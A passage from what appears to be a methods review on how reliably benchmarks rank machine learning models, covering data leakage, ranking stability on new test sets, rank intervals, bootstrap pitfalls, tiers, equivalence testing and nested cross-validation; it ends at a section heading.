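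Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies on detecting depression, in which at least six had this kind of leakage. Another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely for anyone to check. The review's experiments also showed that leakage raised validation scores substantially.

Leakage can change ranks as well as scores, since a flexible model can memorise more about individual speakers than a simple one. More splits don't expose the problem, because every random split of the segments leaks about as much. Splitting by person fixes this by keeping all of one person's data in either the training set or the test set. Varoquaux gives the same rule in the 2022 keynote talk *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, and advises testing at a new site or at a later time where possible.

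Even without leakage, a model may do badly on new data. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced two published depression detectors, one for Chinese interviews and one for Italian. Both reached an F1 or macro-F1 of about 0.95 in cross-validation where no person appeared in both the training and test data. Without retraining, they did much worse on other collections of interviews, which differed in language, interview protocol and definition of depression. This is again evidence about scores, and it doesn't show whether a detector that ranked lower on the original data would have done better on the other collections.

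### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

A well-known test of a ranking on new data comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade. One was ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of objects. They collected 10,000 new images for it from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels as the original team had done. They then tested dozens of existing models on the new test sets without retraining them.

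| Model | Accuracy on the original images (rank) | Accuracy on the new images (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1st) | 72.2% (3rd) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4th) | 72.2% (1st) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21st) | 67.0% (21st) |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% (30th) | 65.3% (30th) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43rd) | 61.9% (44th) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64th) | 44.0% (64th) |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the ranking again changed little.

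Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop: chance in the choice of new images, adaptation of the models to the old test set, and a difference between the two populations. Chance can explain about one point at most with 10,000 images. Adaptation should have flattered the latest models most, since researchers had tuned them through the longest series of experiments on the same test set. Yet the better and generally later models lost less. On average, the accuracies followed a straight line:

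new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original accuracies when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

The ranking held because the same line slopes upward. A model with a higher original accuracy has a higher predicted accuracy on the new images, and a gap of 10 points becomes one of 11. Individual models deviate slightly from the line, enough to reorder models that are only tenths of a point apart. If two models disagree on 10% of images, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is 0.3 points on 10,000 images, close to the original gap of 0.4 points between PNASNet and NASNet. The experiment is strong evidence that ResNet-152 is better than VGG-19, but it doesn't establish which model is the best.

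Moritz Hardt and colleagues have since tested rankings on data that differ more from ImageNet, in work that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews. On two alternative image collections, LAIONet (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) and ImageNot (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2026), scores were far below those on ImageNet, but the rankings were stable. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot, and the improvements from one to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues tested trained models, so this result extends the finding to learning algorithms. But each of the six had advanced the field, and such advances tend to be larger than the gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard.

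Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a claim about ranks needs less support than a claim about scores. A score carries over to new data only if the model is equally accurate there, while a ranking also carries over if all the models get worse by similar amounts. But they note that when experts relabelled ImageNet's images and allowed several correct labels per image, the gains of one model over another shrank.

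### Two analyses of Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their score on the public part throughout the competition and can keep adjusting their models to it, but the score on the private part determines the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions to see whether entrants had adapted too closely to the public part of the test data, and found little sign of it (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was under 2 percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive.

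Five of the 34 had larger gaps. In one, the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Two had private parts of only 100 and 209 examples, and a fourth had a public part of 90. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings in its test set, but they came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, to guard against overfitting from repeated use.

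Varoquaux and Cheplygina's 2022 analysis of medical-imaging competitions is less reassuring. Varoquaux shows four of its cases in the keynote. The analysis compared the winner's lead over the top 10% of entries with the noise, measured by how much scores differed between the public and private parts. The lead was smaller than the noise in a competition on recognising schizophrenia, with 120 test cases, and in one on lung cancer, with at most 1,000 cases. In a competition on tracing nerves in 5,500 images, the winner's improvement was real. In another on outlining lung tumours, entries did worse on the private part, a sign of overfitting.

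The two analyses are compatible because they address different questions. Roelofs and colleagues asked whether public scores were systematically too high, while Varoquaux and Cheplygina asked whether the winner's lead was larger than the noise. Even if scores are right on average and accurate to within a point, the order of the top twenty entries can be due to chance when they are only half a point apart. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes of rank out of their analysis because entries with nearly equal scores can change places even when nobody has overfitted.

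The size of the test set also matters. In the 2019 analysis, the accuracy-scored competition with the most submissions had 249,343 private test examples. If two models disagree on 20% of examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.09 percentage points on a test set of that size and 4.1 points on one with 120 examples.

A simple formula shows how one test can order a whole field well and its leaders badly. Let V be the variance of the models' true accuracies and E the variance of the chance error that is specific to each model. If two independent test sets are equally large, the correlation between the models' scores on them is about

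V / (V + E)

Suppose the chance error on each of two test sets has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between their scores on the two sets is 64/65, or 0.98. For a group of leading models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The models that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet, with accuracies from 21% to 83%, resemble the first group, while the top entries in a Kaggle competition resemble the second.

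The public and private parts are usually random samples of the same data, so neither analysis can show whether a ranking would hold in another hospital. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, calls a random split of an existing benchmark the weakest test of a ranking, since passing it is uninformative even though failing it is strong evidence against the ranking. This slightly undervalues the test for small test sets, where passing at least makes chance a less likely explanation for the ranking.

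### New questions, rewritten questions and other uses

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare their rankings with rankings on other data. The agreement is highest when the new data are most like the old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 24 entries on public tasks and again on held-out tasks. Kendall's tau was 0.88, which means that about 17 of the 276 pairs of entries changed order.

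*SHELF* (2026) tested whether artificial library data can replace real data for ranking embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that computers can compare them. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings. In early results on the subject classification task, the ranking from the artificial data had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from one real collection and 0.78 with that from another. With the final set of 24 models, the correlation between the two real collections' rankings was 0.96. A preregistered test then required a correlation of at least 0.6 on at least three of four versions of the task, and all four met it.

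Rewriting the questions can change a ranking more. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered test texts, for instance by expanding, summarising or translating them, and ranked embedding models again. The average tau between the old and new rankings was 0.56 for English, equivalent to 22% of model pairs switching order, and 0.76 for multilingual data. Because the rewriting was partly random, the researchers ran it three times. The three new rankings agreed better with one another than with the original, so randomness in the rewriting was not the main cause of the change.

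*BenchBrowser* (2026) compares the ranking of language models on a benchmark with their ranking on items retrieved for a particular use. Low agreement could mean that there were too few retrieved items. As a similar control, the researchers drew random subsets of the same size from the benchmark itself and compared their rankings. Those mostly agreed well, while the ranking on the retrieved items did not. The small number of items therefore couldn't explain the disagreement, and the benchmark would have passed a test based on resampling its own questions.

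Language models may also differ in how familiar they are with a type of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings disagreed when the models were tested without practice, but agreed much better after every model had practised the task. Differences in familiarity may be one reason why rankings of language models are less stable than those on ImageNet, where most of the classifiers were trained on the same images. The ranking after practice is more useful to someone who plans to train a model further, but someone who will use the models as they are still needs the ranking without practice.

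### Can part of a large data set stand in for a small one?

To learn how methods perform on small data, researchers often use only a few hundred records from a large data set. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) is a preregistered test of this shortcut. It compares seven methods for generating artificial records, which a hospital could share in place of real patients' data. To score each method, Shrivastava trained classifiers on its artificial records and measured the classifiers' AUC on real ones.

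Shrivastava cut eight large data sets down to various sizes, starting at 200 training records, and also used four small clinical data sets with 179 to 460 training records. Shrivastava then compared the ranking of seven methods on each small data set with their ranking on every large one, cut to the nearest size. The average tau for each small data set was between 0.57 and 0.64, and single comparisons ranged from 0.24 to 0.90. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that about four pairs are in opposite order.

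On the large data sets, SMOTE (a simple method that interpolates between existing records) or one of its variants usually ranked first. On three of the four small ones, a neural network ranked first or tied for first. Shrivastava concludes that a reduced large data set is not a reliable substitute for a small one, but stresses that four small data sets are too few to settle the question.

With 200 training records, the study's rankings on the eight large data sets agree with one another at an average tau of only about 0.6, no better than they agree with the rankings on the small ones. A neural network also came first on three of those eight. At this training size, the ranking on any one data set seems to be only a moderate guide to the ranking on another, whether or not the data set was originally large.

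The surprising results on the small data sets were also close. The neural networks won twice, by 0.001 and 0.014 in AUC, and tied once. Both margins were smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. These test sets had only about 60 to 150 patients, so chance differences in which patients were included probably added to the disagreement.

Rankings were steadier when the data set stayed the same and only its size changed. Between 200 and 500 training records, the order of the three neural networks did not change on seven of the eight large data sets, and one pair swapped on the eighth. This contradicted Shrivastava's prediction that the order would be unstable at small sizes.

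### From simulated to real decisions

For many users, the most important new data are the outcomes of real decisions. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) ranked 12 language models by how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, such as adding staff in the evening. The same models then forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Siddiqui and Perera disguised the cases and left out those where a model appeared to know the outcome. Only a third of the cases concerned call centres, and about half concerned software teams adopting AI coding tools.

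The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 and put 89% of the pairs of models in the same order. Ranking the models by price would have put 67% of pairs in the right order. Ranking them by their positions on LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, would have put 60% in the right order, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, although LMArena didn't list all 12 models.

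When Siddiqui and Perera resampled the real cases, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.50 to 0.92. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the benchmark ranking as exact. As elsewhere, the middle of the ranking was uncertain, with very similar scores for the models in fourth to eighth place on the real cases. The model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth. A test of whether the models' scores on the real cases differed at all gave a P value of 0.07.

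The agreement depends most on two changes at one American bank. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.73. Siddiqui and Perera had also used that bank's records to check their simulator, so these two cases are less independent of the benchmark than the rest. Models also score better in both rankings if they give a realistic range around each forecast, and models that did this well in the simulation tended to do it well on the real cases. Siddiqui and Perera can't say how much of the agreement comes from this skill and how much from accurate estimates of the effects.

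## How can a ranking be reported with its uncertainty?

Leaderboards usually show one rank per model. Some also show a confidence interval for each score, and readers tend to treat two models as tied when their intervals overlap, even though the difference may be real. A better leaderboard would give each model a *rank interval*, the range of positions consistent with the data.

### Overlapping score intervals

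*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models at points where a deployed AI agent had gone wrong, for example by retrying a failed job without reading the error log. Claude Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 33.5% of the time (95% interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 29.3% (24.8% to 34.0%). The two intervals overlap by more than 5 points, yet the interval for the difference between the models runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so the lead is statistically significant.

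Suppose two scores have the same standard error s and a correlation of r. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92s apart. The difference between them is already significant at

1.96 × s × √( 2(1 − r) )

When the models are tested on separate test sets, the correlation r is 0 and the threshold is 2.77s. When they are tested on the same cases, r is usually positive and the threshold is lower still. The published intervals for Opus and DeepSeek imply that r is about 0.86, which gives a threshold of roughly 1.04s, about a quarter of the gap needed for their intervals not to overlap.

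In a long table, even intervals that don't overlap can mislead. If two models are scored on separate test sets and their intervals just touch, the P value is about 0.006. That is convincing for a single comparison but is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 for a table of ten models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) warns that ranks inferred from separate score intervals can be too cautious or misleading, depending on the true scores.

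### Rank intervals for four models

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, start from differences instead. They ranked parts of the United States by children's upward mobility, but the method works for anything with a score. For M models, with rank 1 the best, the steps are:

1. Test every pair of models on their paired differences.
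2. Correct the results for the number of pairs.
3. For each model, count the models shown to be better and the models shown to be worse.
4. Start the model's interval at 1 plus the number shown to be better, and end it at M minus the number shown to be worse.

Suppose models C, D, E and F answer the same 400 questions and score 82%, 77%, 75% and 66%. For each of the six pairs, the table gives the P value from the exact McNemar test and the threshold that Holm's method sets.

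| Pair | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | P value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and F | 82 | 18 | under 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| D and F | 70 | 26 | under 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| E and F | 67 | 31 | under 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| C and E | 54 | 26 | 0.002 | 0.0167 |
| C and D | 49 | 29 | 0.031 | 0.0250 |
| D and E | 42 | 34 | 0.42 | not reached |

The first four differences are significant. C's lead over D would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but is not at the corrected one, so Holm's method stops there. Counting the significant differences then gives the rank intervals.

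| Model | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | none | E, F | 1 to 2 |
| D | none | F | 1 to 3 |
| E | C | F | 2 to 3 |
| F | C, D, E | none | 4 |

If the four findings are correct, these intervals must contain the true ranks. For example, C is ahead of two models, so it can't be lower than second. The score intervals of C (78% to 86%) and E (71% to 79%) overlap, but the paired test finds a difference between them.

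Another possible error is to identify the worse of two models as the better one, and Mogstad and colleagues require the correction to account for this too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, account for it by testing each direction separately, which makes twelve one-sided tests for four models. The intervals do not change here.

### One model or the whole table

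The intervals above are built so that, in at least 95% of repetitions of the experiment, all four would contain the true ranks. Someone who cares about only one model, and chose it before seeing the results, can correct for fewer comparisons. For C, there are three instead of six. C's lead over D is the last of the three in Holm's method, so its threshold is 0.05. Its P value of 0.031 is below that, so C's interval shrinks to first place only.

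D's own interval is still 1 to 3, which includes first place. The two intervals can seem contradictory because each is a separate statement with its own 5% risk of error. In a table of 20 such intervals, one could be wrong on average. These intervals are also unreliable for a model chosen because it did well, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend the wider whole-table intervals for that purpose.

A buyer may only want to know which models could be the best. In the example, these are C and D, the models whose whole-table intervals include 1. A list of candidates for the top few places can name many more models than there are places. In an illustration with five US regions, Mogstad and colleagues found that only one could be first, but four could be among the top two. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free R software that computes all three kinds of result.

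### What counts as one observation

The P values in a ranking depend on what the test treats as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini examined this with 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They drew 100 questions per subject and used answers to each question under 100 differently worded prompts, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. They built rank intervals from the same answers in three ways, each for one model at a time.

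| One observation is | Number | Result | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| an answer | 570,000 | the models are clearly separated | this particular set of questions and prompts |
| a prompt variant, averaged over all questions | 100 | much the same | new wordings of the same questions |
| a subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth | new subjects of a similar kind |

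The average difference between two models is the same in all three analyses, but its standard error changes. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of answers. If all 570,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.06 points. Suppose also that one model's lead varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 5 points. Treating the 57 subjects as the observations then gives a standard error of 5/√57, or 0.66 points, which is eleven times as large. A half-point lead that would look beyond doubt if the answers were treated as independent would be well within chance when subjects are the observations.

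There are fewer subjects than prompt variants, which could have explained the wider intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the prompt analysis with only 57 randomly chosen variants, and the result hardly changed. The models' relative performance varies more across subjects than across prompt wordings.

The unit we resample or test therefore determines what the claim covers. If a company will only use these 57 subjects, variation between subjects is no reason to doubt the ranking. A claim about new subjects also assumes that the 57 are like a random sample, but the makers of MMLU chose them deliberately.

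A user interested in one subject needs a ranking for that subject. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) could distinguish several groups of models in clinical knowledge, but in virology nearly all the models were indistinguishable. For an untested subject, they propose a prediction interval. They compute a model's rank interval in every tested subject, then drop roughly the most extreme quarter of the lower ends and of the upper ends. With these settings the method guarantees only 45% coverage, so the interval describes a model's typical rank and can't be relied on to contain its rank in a new subject. On MMLU, the ranks of every model except Llama-3-70B-Instruct varied considerably with the subject.

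### Why bootstrapped ranks fail near ties

A simple way to report a ranking's uncertainty is to give the middle 95% of each model's ranks over bootstrap resamples, as many studies do. These intervals work when the gaps between models are clear, but they are too narrow when models are nearly tied.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) explains the failure with an example of five equally good competitors. On new data, each would be equally likely to take any place from first to fifth, so its average rank is 3 and the variance of its rank is 2. Suppose chance has raised one competitor's score by one standard error in the data we have, while the other four have equal scores. This lead carries over to the resamples, where that competitor's rank has an average of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4, so its rank looks both better and more certain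 than it is.

A large enough test set will reveal a real gap between two models, because the standard error shrinks as the test set grows while the gap stays the same size. A larger test set does not solve the problem for models that are exactly tied, because a lead produced by chance shrinks along with the standard error and remains just as large relative to it.

Hall and Miller suggest drawing resamples smaller than the data set, as Xu and colleagues did with leaderboards of language models. Hall and Miller tried this on 75 Australian secondary schools ranked by exam results. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were just over 14 places wide on average. Resamples with 35.5% as many exams made the intervals 58% wider, and the widest then covered 81% of the possible ranks. The drawback is that the width of the intervals depends on the resample size, which someone has to choose.

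Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, found that Bayesian rank intervals can also fall short of their stated coverage. They propose a modified definition of rank that allows for near ties. Mogstad and colleagues object that this method, too, requires the user to make delicate choices.

Pairwise methods avoid the problem because they don't estimate how a rank is distributed. They need only valid intervals for the differences between scores. If two models are nearly tied, the interval for their difference will usually contain zero, and the pair remains undecided. The bootstrap can still help to build these intervals. For every resample, we measure how far each difference moves from its observed value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement among all the pairs. If c is the value that this largest movement exceeds in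 only 5% of resamples, the interval for each pair is

observed difference ± c × standard error

For ten equally precise, independent scores, c is about 3.16, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison. This method relies on large samples, so exact tests and Holm's correction are safer with a few dozen examples.

In simulations for the leaderboard study, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrapped rank intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. The pairwise intervals contained it at least 98% of the time in both cases. An interval counted as correct only if it included every place that the tied models shared. The bootstrap would score higher under a less strict standard, but an interval that omits some of those places still overstates the certainty of a tied model's position.

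Bootstrapping the ranks on the 56 people from E-DAIC gave the winner a range from 1st to 19th place. This range is probably too narrow, because there were 96 classifiers and many of their scores were close.

The bottom of a ranking is sometimes more certain than the top. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the last of eight models kept its place in 99% of resamples, while the top two each kept theirs in 68%. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how consistently a model gave the same output. The last model was 0.19 behind the next, while the top two were 0.02 apart. The top-ranked model also had usable results for only three prompts.

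### Two rankings of language models

Min and colleagues used their system to build 107 small benchmarks, each testing for a particular kind of bad behaviour in an agent. They resampled whole benchmarks 5,000 times to measure the uncertainty of the ranking. Opus came first in 99.9% of the resamples. The models in 2nd to 5th place scored from 27.2% to 29.3%, with no reliable difference between models in adjacent places. The last four scored between 22.9% and 23.5%, and each could have placed anywhere from 6th to 9th.

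These bootstrapped ranks are not corrected for the number of pairs. Opus leads the second model by about 3.4 standard errors, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs. The evidence for the boundary between 5th and 6th place is weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol was 3.7 points ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4 and a P value of about 0.008. This does not meet Holm's threshold, which would be 0.004 even if the other 23 comparisons between the three groups had all passed. A rank interval for GPT-5.6-Sol that corrected for all pairs in the table would therefore extend beyond 5th place.

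The benchmarks may not be fully independent either, because 87 of the 107 cover only 28 families of behaviour. A model that ranks securely first on average can still do poorly on one kind of task. When an error message stated how to fix the problem, Opus responded appropriately in 27.8% of cases, while Kimi-K3, which ranked 8th overall, did so in 57.8%.

Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine older models on MMLU found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. This result can also be expressed as rank intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could each be 1st or 2nd, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B could each be 5th or 6th, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B could each be 8th or 9th. The other three models each have a single rank.

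A paired test would probably separate all three pairs, but only for a claim about these subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 0.8 points. If that lead varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier calculation, it would be only 1.2 standard errors above zero for a claim about new subjects. Anyone who publishes a rank interval should therefore say what they resampled or tested.

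### Tiers

Some leaderboards replace exact ranks with tiers of models whose differences could be due to chance. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 language models on tasks from German public administration. Its top tier contains 16 models for question answering but only one for summarisation.

Dalerci and colleagues place a model in the top tier if its score interval overlaps the leader's. In question answering, this puts 16 models in the top tier, though paired comparisons would probably separate some of them. The size of the tier also depends on how the benchmark combines its data sets. Each data set counts equally, so the small ones add a lot of noise. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted the data sets by size instead, the tier shrank to 4 models. They kept the equal weights because the smaller data sets are closer to the work of German authorities. That is a sensible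 reason, but with equal weights the tier partly reflects how little data there is.

Tiers can also suggest differences that the data don't show. In the four-model example, the data separate C from E, but they don't separate D from either. Placing D in a tier with one of them would suggest that it differs from the other. A list of the established differences, which mathematicians call a *partial order*, avoids this problem. Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend leaving a ranking incomplete in this way when the data don't support a strict order. Tiers are easier to read, and they do little harm if the boundaries fall at clear gaps, as the one below Opus does.

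### Practical equivalence

Models that share a tier may still differ in quality. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that users can choose among the 16 models by other criteria, such as energy use, without sacrificing quality, but their results don't establish that. A typical interval in question answering is 2.8 points wide, so two intervals can overlap when the scores are almost 3 points apart. A smaller test set would have put even more models in the top tier, although the models themselves would have been no better.

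To show that two models are equivalent, we first have to decide how large a difference would matter. Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin of 2 percentage points as an example, and count one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that. With this margin, the rank intervals on MMLU overlap even when every answer counts as an observation, because many of the differences that had looked certain are either below 2 points or not significantly above it. Evaluators should set the margin in advance, or on a separate part of the data, so that they can't choose it to get the ranking they want.

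A lead that is not significantly larger than the margin may still be larger, so equivalence needs its own test. The usual test computes a 90% interval for the difference and declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. The possible conclusions are then that one model is better by more than the margin, that the two are equivalent, or that the data are insufficient to decide.

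In the example, D scores 2 points higher than E, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from E being 1.6 points better to D being 5.6 points better, so the result is undecided with an equivalence margin of 2 points. If the two models were truly equal but still disagreed on 19% of questions, as they do here, a test would need about 4,100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within that margin.

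If two classifiers got the same score on the 56 people of E-DAIC but disagreed on 20% of them, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores would still extend almost 10 points on either side of zero.

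## What should an evaluator with few examples do?

An evaluator who has 275 labelled interviews and cannot get more can still choose how to use them. The choice depends mainly on whether retraining the models is practical and whether there is more than one data set.

| Situation | Procedure | Main cost | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that are cheap to retrain | Repeated nested cross-validation on all the data | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | How the algorithms would do with another data set |
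| Models too costly to retrain | One split, fixed in advance, and a paired test | Examples withheld from training | Whether the algorithm or a lucky training run deserves the credit |
| Fixed models reached through an interface | All examples used for testing, with several answers to each | Fees for answers and marking | Performance on kinds of question that the test lacks |
| Several small data sets for one task | A comparison within each data set, then a pooled estimate | Assumptions about how data sets differ | Whether the next data set resembles these |

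### Models that are cheap to retrain

Most learning algorithms have settings to tune, and an evaluator with few examples has to use the same small data set for both tuning and scoring. A common shortcut is to cross-validate every setting, keep the best one and report its score. That score is too optimistic, for the same reason that the top-scoring model among many looks better than it is.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on pure noise. Each simulated data set had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. They tuned a classifier that assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average. The cross-validated error of its best setting averaged 37.8% across the data sets and was below 30% in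 18.5% of them.

*Nested cross-validation* removes this bias by treating the tuning as part of the algorithm:

1. Cut the data into outer parts, for instance five, and set the first one aside.
2. Within the other four, run a separate cross-validation for every candidate setting.
3. Pick the setting with the best inner score and retrain with it on all four parts.
4. Score the resulting model on the part set aside, which played no role in the choice.
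5. Do the same for each of the other outer parts and average the five scores.

An evaluator comparing two algorithms should use the same outer parts for both. Tuning may produce different settings in different rounds, which is fine because the score measures the whole procedure. To get the model for actual use, the evaluator runs the tuning once more on all the data.

On the noise data, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but another sample of noise would not have helped the classifier. The excess more likely comes from leaving out one sample at a time. The classifier then trains on 19 samples from the left-out sample's class and 20 from the other, which tilts it slightly towards the wrong answer.

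Biased tuning can also create a false winner. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers on 13 data sets. When they tuned each classifier separately in every split, the average ranks were nearly equal, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then tuned one classifier with a shortcut that was popular at the time, which tunes on the first five splits and uses the median of those settings for every split. That classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, and its lead over the other two became statistically significant. On a heart disease data set, the shortcut lowered its error by 1.0 points, while the three properly tuned classifiers differed by at most 0.14 points.

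A comparison can be unfair even when every classifier uses the same shortcut. Cawley and Talbot found that the bias differed significantly between two of the classifiers on five of the 13 data sets, always in favour of the same one. The shortcut helped most when the tuning was least reliable.

The result of nested cross-validation still depends on how the data is randomly split. In *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024) predicted students' answers to one question in a physics test from their other answers. They ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

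| Students | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

With 25 students, the random seed determined whether the classifier looked useless or fairly good. Steinert and colleagues therefore average over repetitions, and conclude that the average depends only slightly on chance. Their conclusion holds only for chance in how the data are split. The subset of 50 students gave a higher average than all 515, although more training data usually helps, so those 50 may have been easier to predict.

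For small data sets, *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repetitions, which can require many training runs. Steinert and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings with ten outer and five inner parts, so one pass took 10 × (5 × 180 + 1) = 9,010 training runs, and five passes took about 45,000. That is feasible for a simple classifier and 50 students. For slower methods, the evaluator can try fewer settings or, as Eve and colleagues suggest, check after three to five splits whether more are likely to help. They also mention *racing*, an older technique that drops a candidate as soon as it is almost certainly worse than a rival.

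Repetition makes it more likely that the better algorithm comes out ahead, but it seldom makes the lead significant on data sets this small.

### The case against a single random split

Cross-validation is still uncommon in medicine. Eve and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 14% of 10,963 machine learning studies in healthcare reported using it. Many researchers instead divide their patients once at random and present this as a strength of the study.

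Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, argue that splitting the data once into a training part and a test part is a weakness. The training part is smaller than it needs to be, so the model is worse, and the test part is too small to measure how good the model is. They illustrate this with data on 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew 500 samples of each of several sizes and built a model to predict death from four useful measurements and ten random ones.

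With 200 patients and a 70/30 split, the model is trained on 140 patients and tested on 60. At the overall death rate, the training set has about 21 deaths and the test set about 9. The test scores varied widely and were too low on average, compared with the AUC of 0.815 for a model built on all the patients. A 90/10 split made the scores vary even more.

Collins and colleagues recommend building the model on all the patients and using the bootstrap to estimate how much its score on its own training data overstates its performance. The evaluator draws a bootstrap sample, builds a model on it with all the usual steps, and scores that model on both the bootstrap sample and the original data. The difference is the *optimism*. The evaluator averages the optimism over at least 500 samples and subtracts that average from the original model's score to get the corrected estimate. In their simulation,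 this estimate came closer to the large-sample value than the split did.

The correction suits simple regression models but can distort a ranking that includes methods that can memorise their training data. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example makes no errors on its own training data, even when two equally common labels are assigned at random. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples. A classifier trained on it gets those examples right and half of the others wrong, so its error on the original data is about 18%. The corrected estimate is therefore also about 18%, although the true error is 50%. Cross-validation tests every model on examples it hasn't seen, so it is safer for comparing different kinds of algorithm.

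### Models too costly to retrain

Collins and colleagues make an exception for models so complex that resampling is impractical, but in that case they recommend very large training and test sets, which an evaluator with 1,000 examples doesn't have. If two models disagree on 20% of cases, a test set of 200 can detect a gap of about 9 points with 80% power, and a test set of 500 can detect a gap of about 5.6 points. The larger test set leaves only 500 examples for training, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other.

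However the data is divided, the evaluator should set the test examples aside before doing anything else. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Lones (2021) advises using them only once, at the end of the project, and choosing among candidate models on separate validation examples. Even rescaling each variable using its average over the whole data set passes information from the test set into training.

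An evaluator can learn little about how algorithms compare from one training run of each. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) reviewed 415 papers in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* and warn that when labels are scarce, changing only the random seed can produce a completely different ranking. If the budget allows a few more runs, the evaluator should use new splits of the data rather than the old split with new seeds.

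### Fixed models reached through an interface

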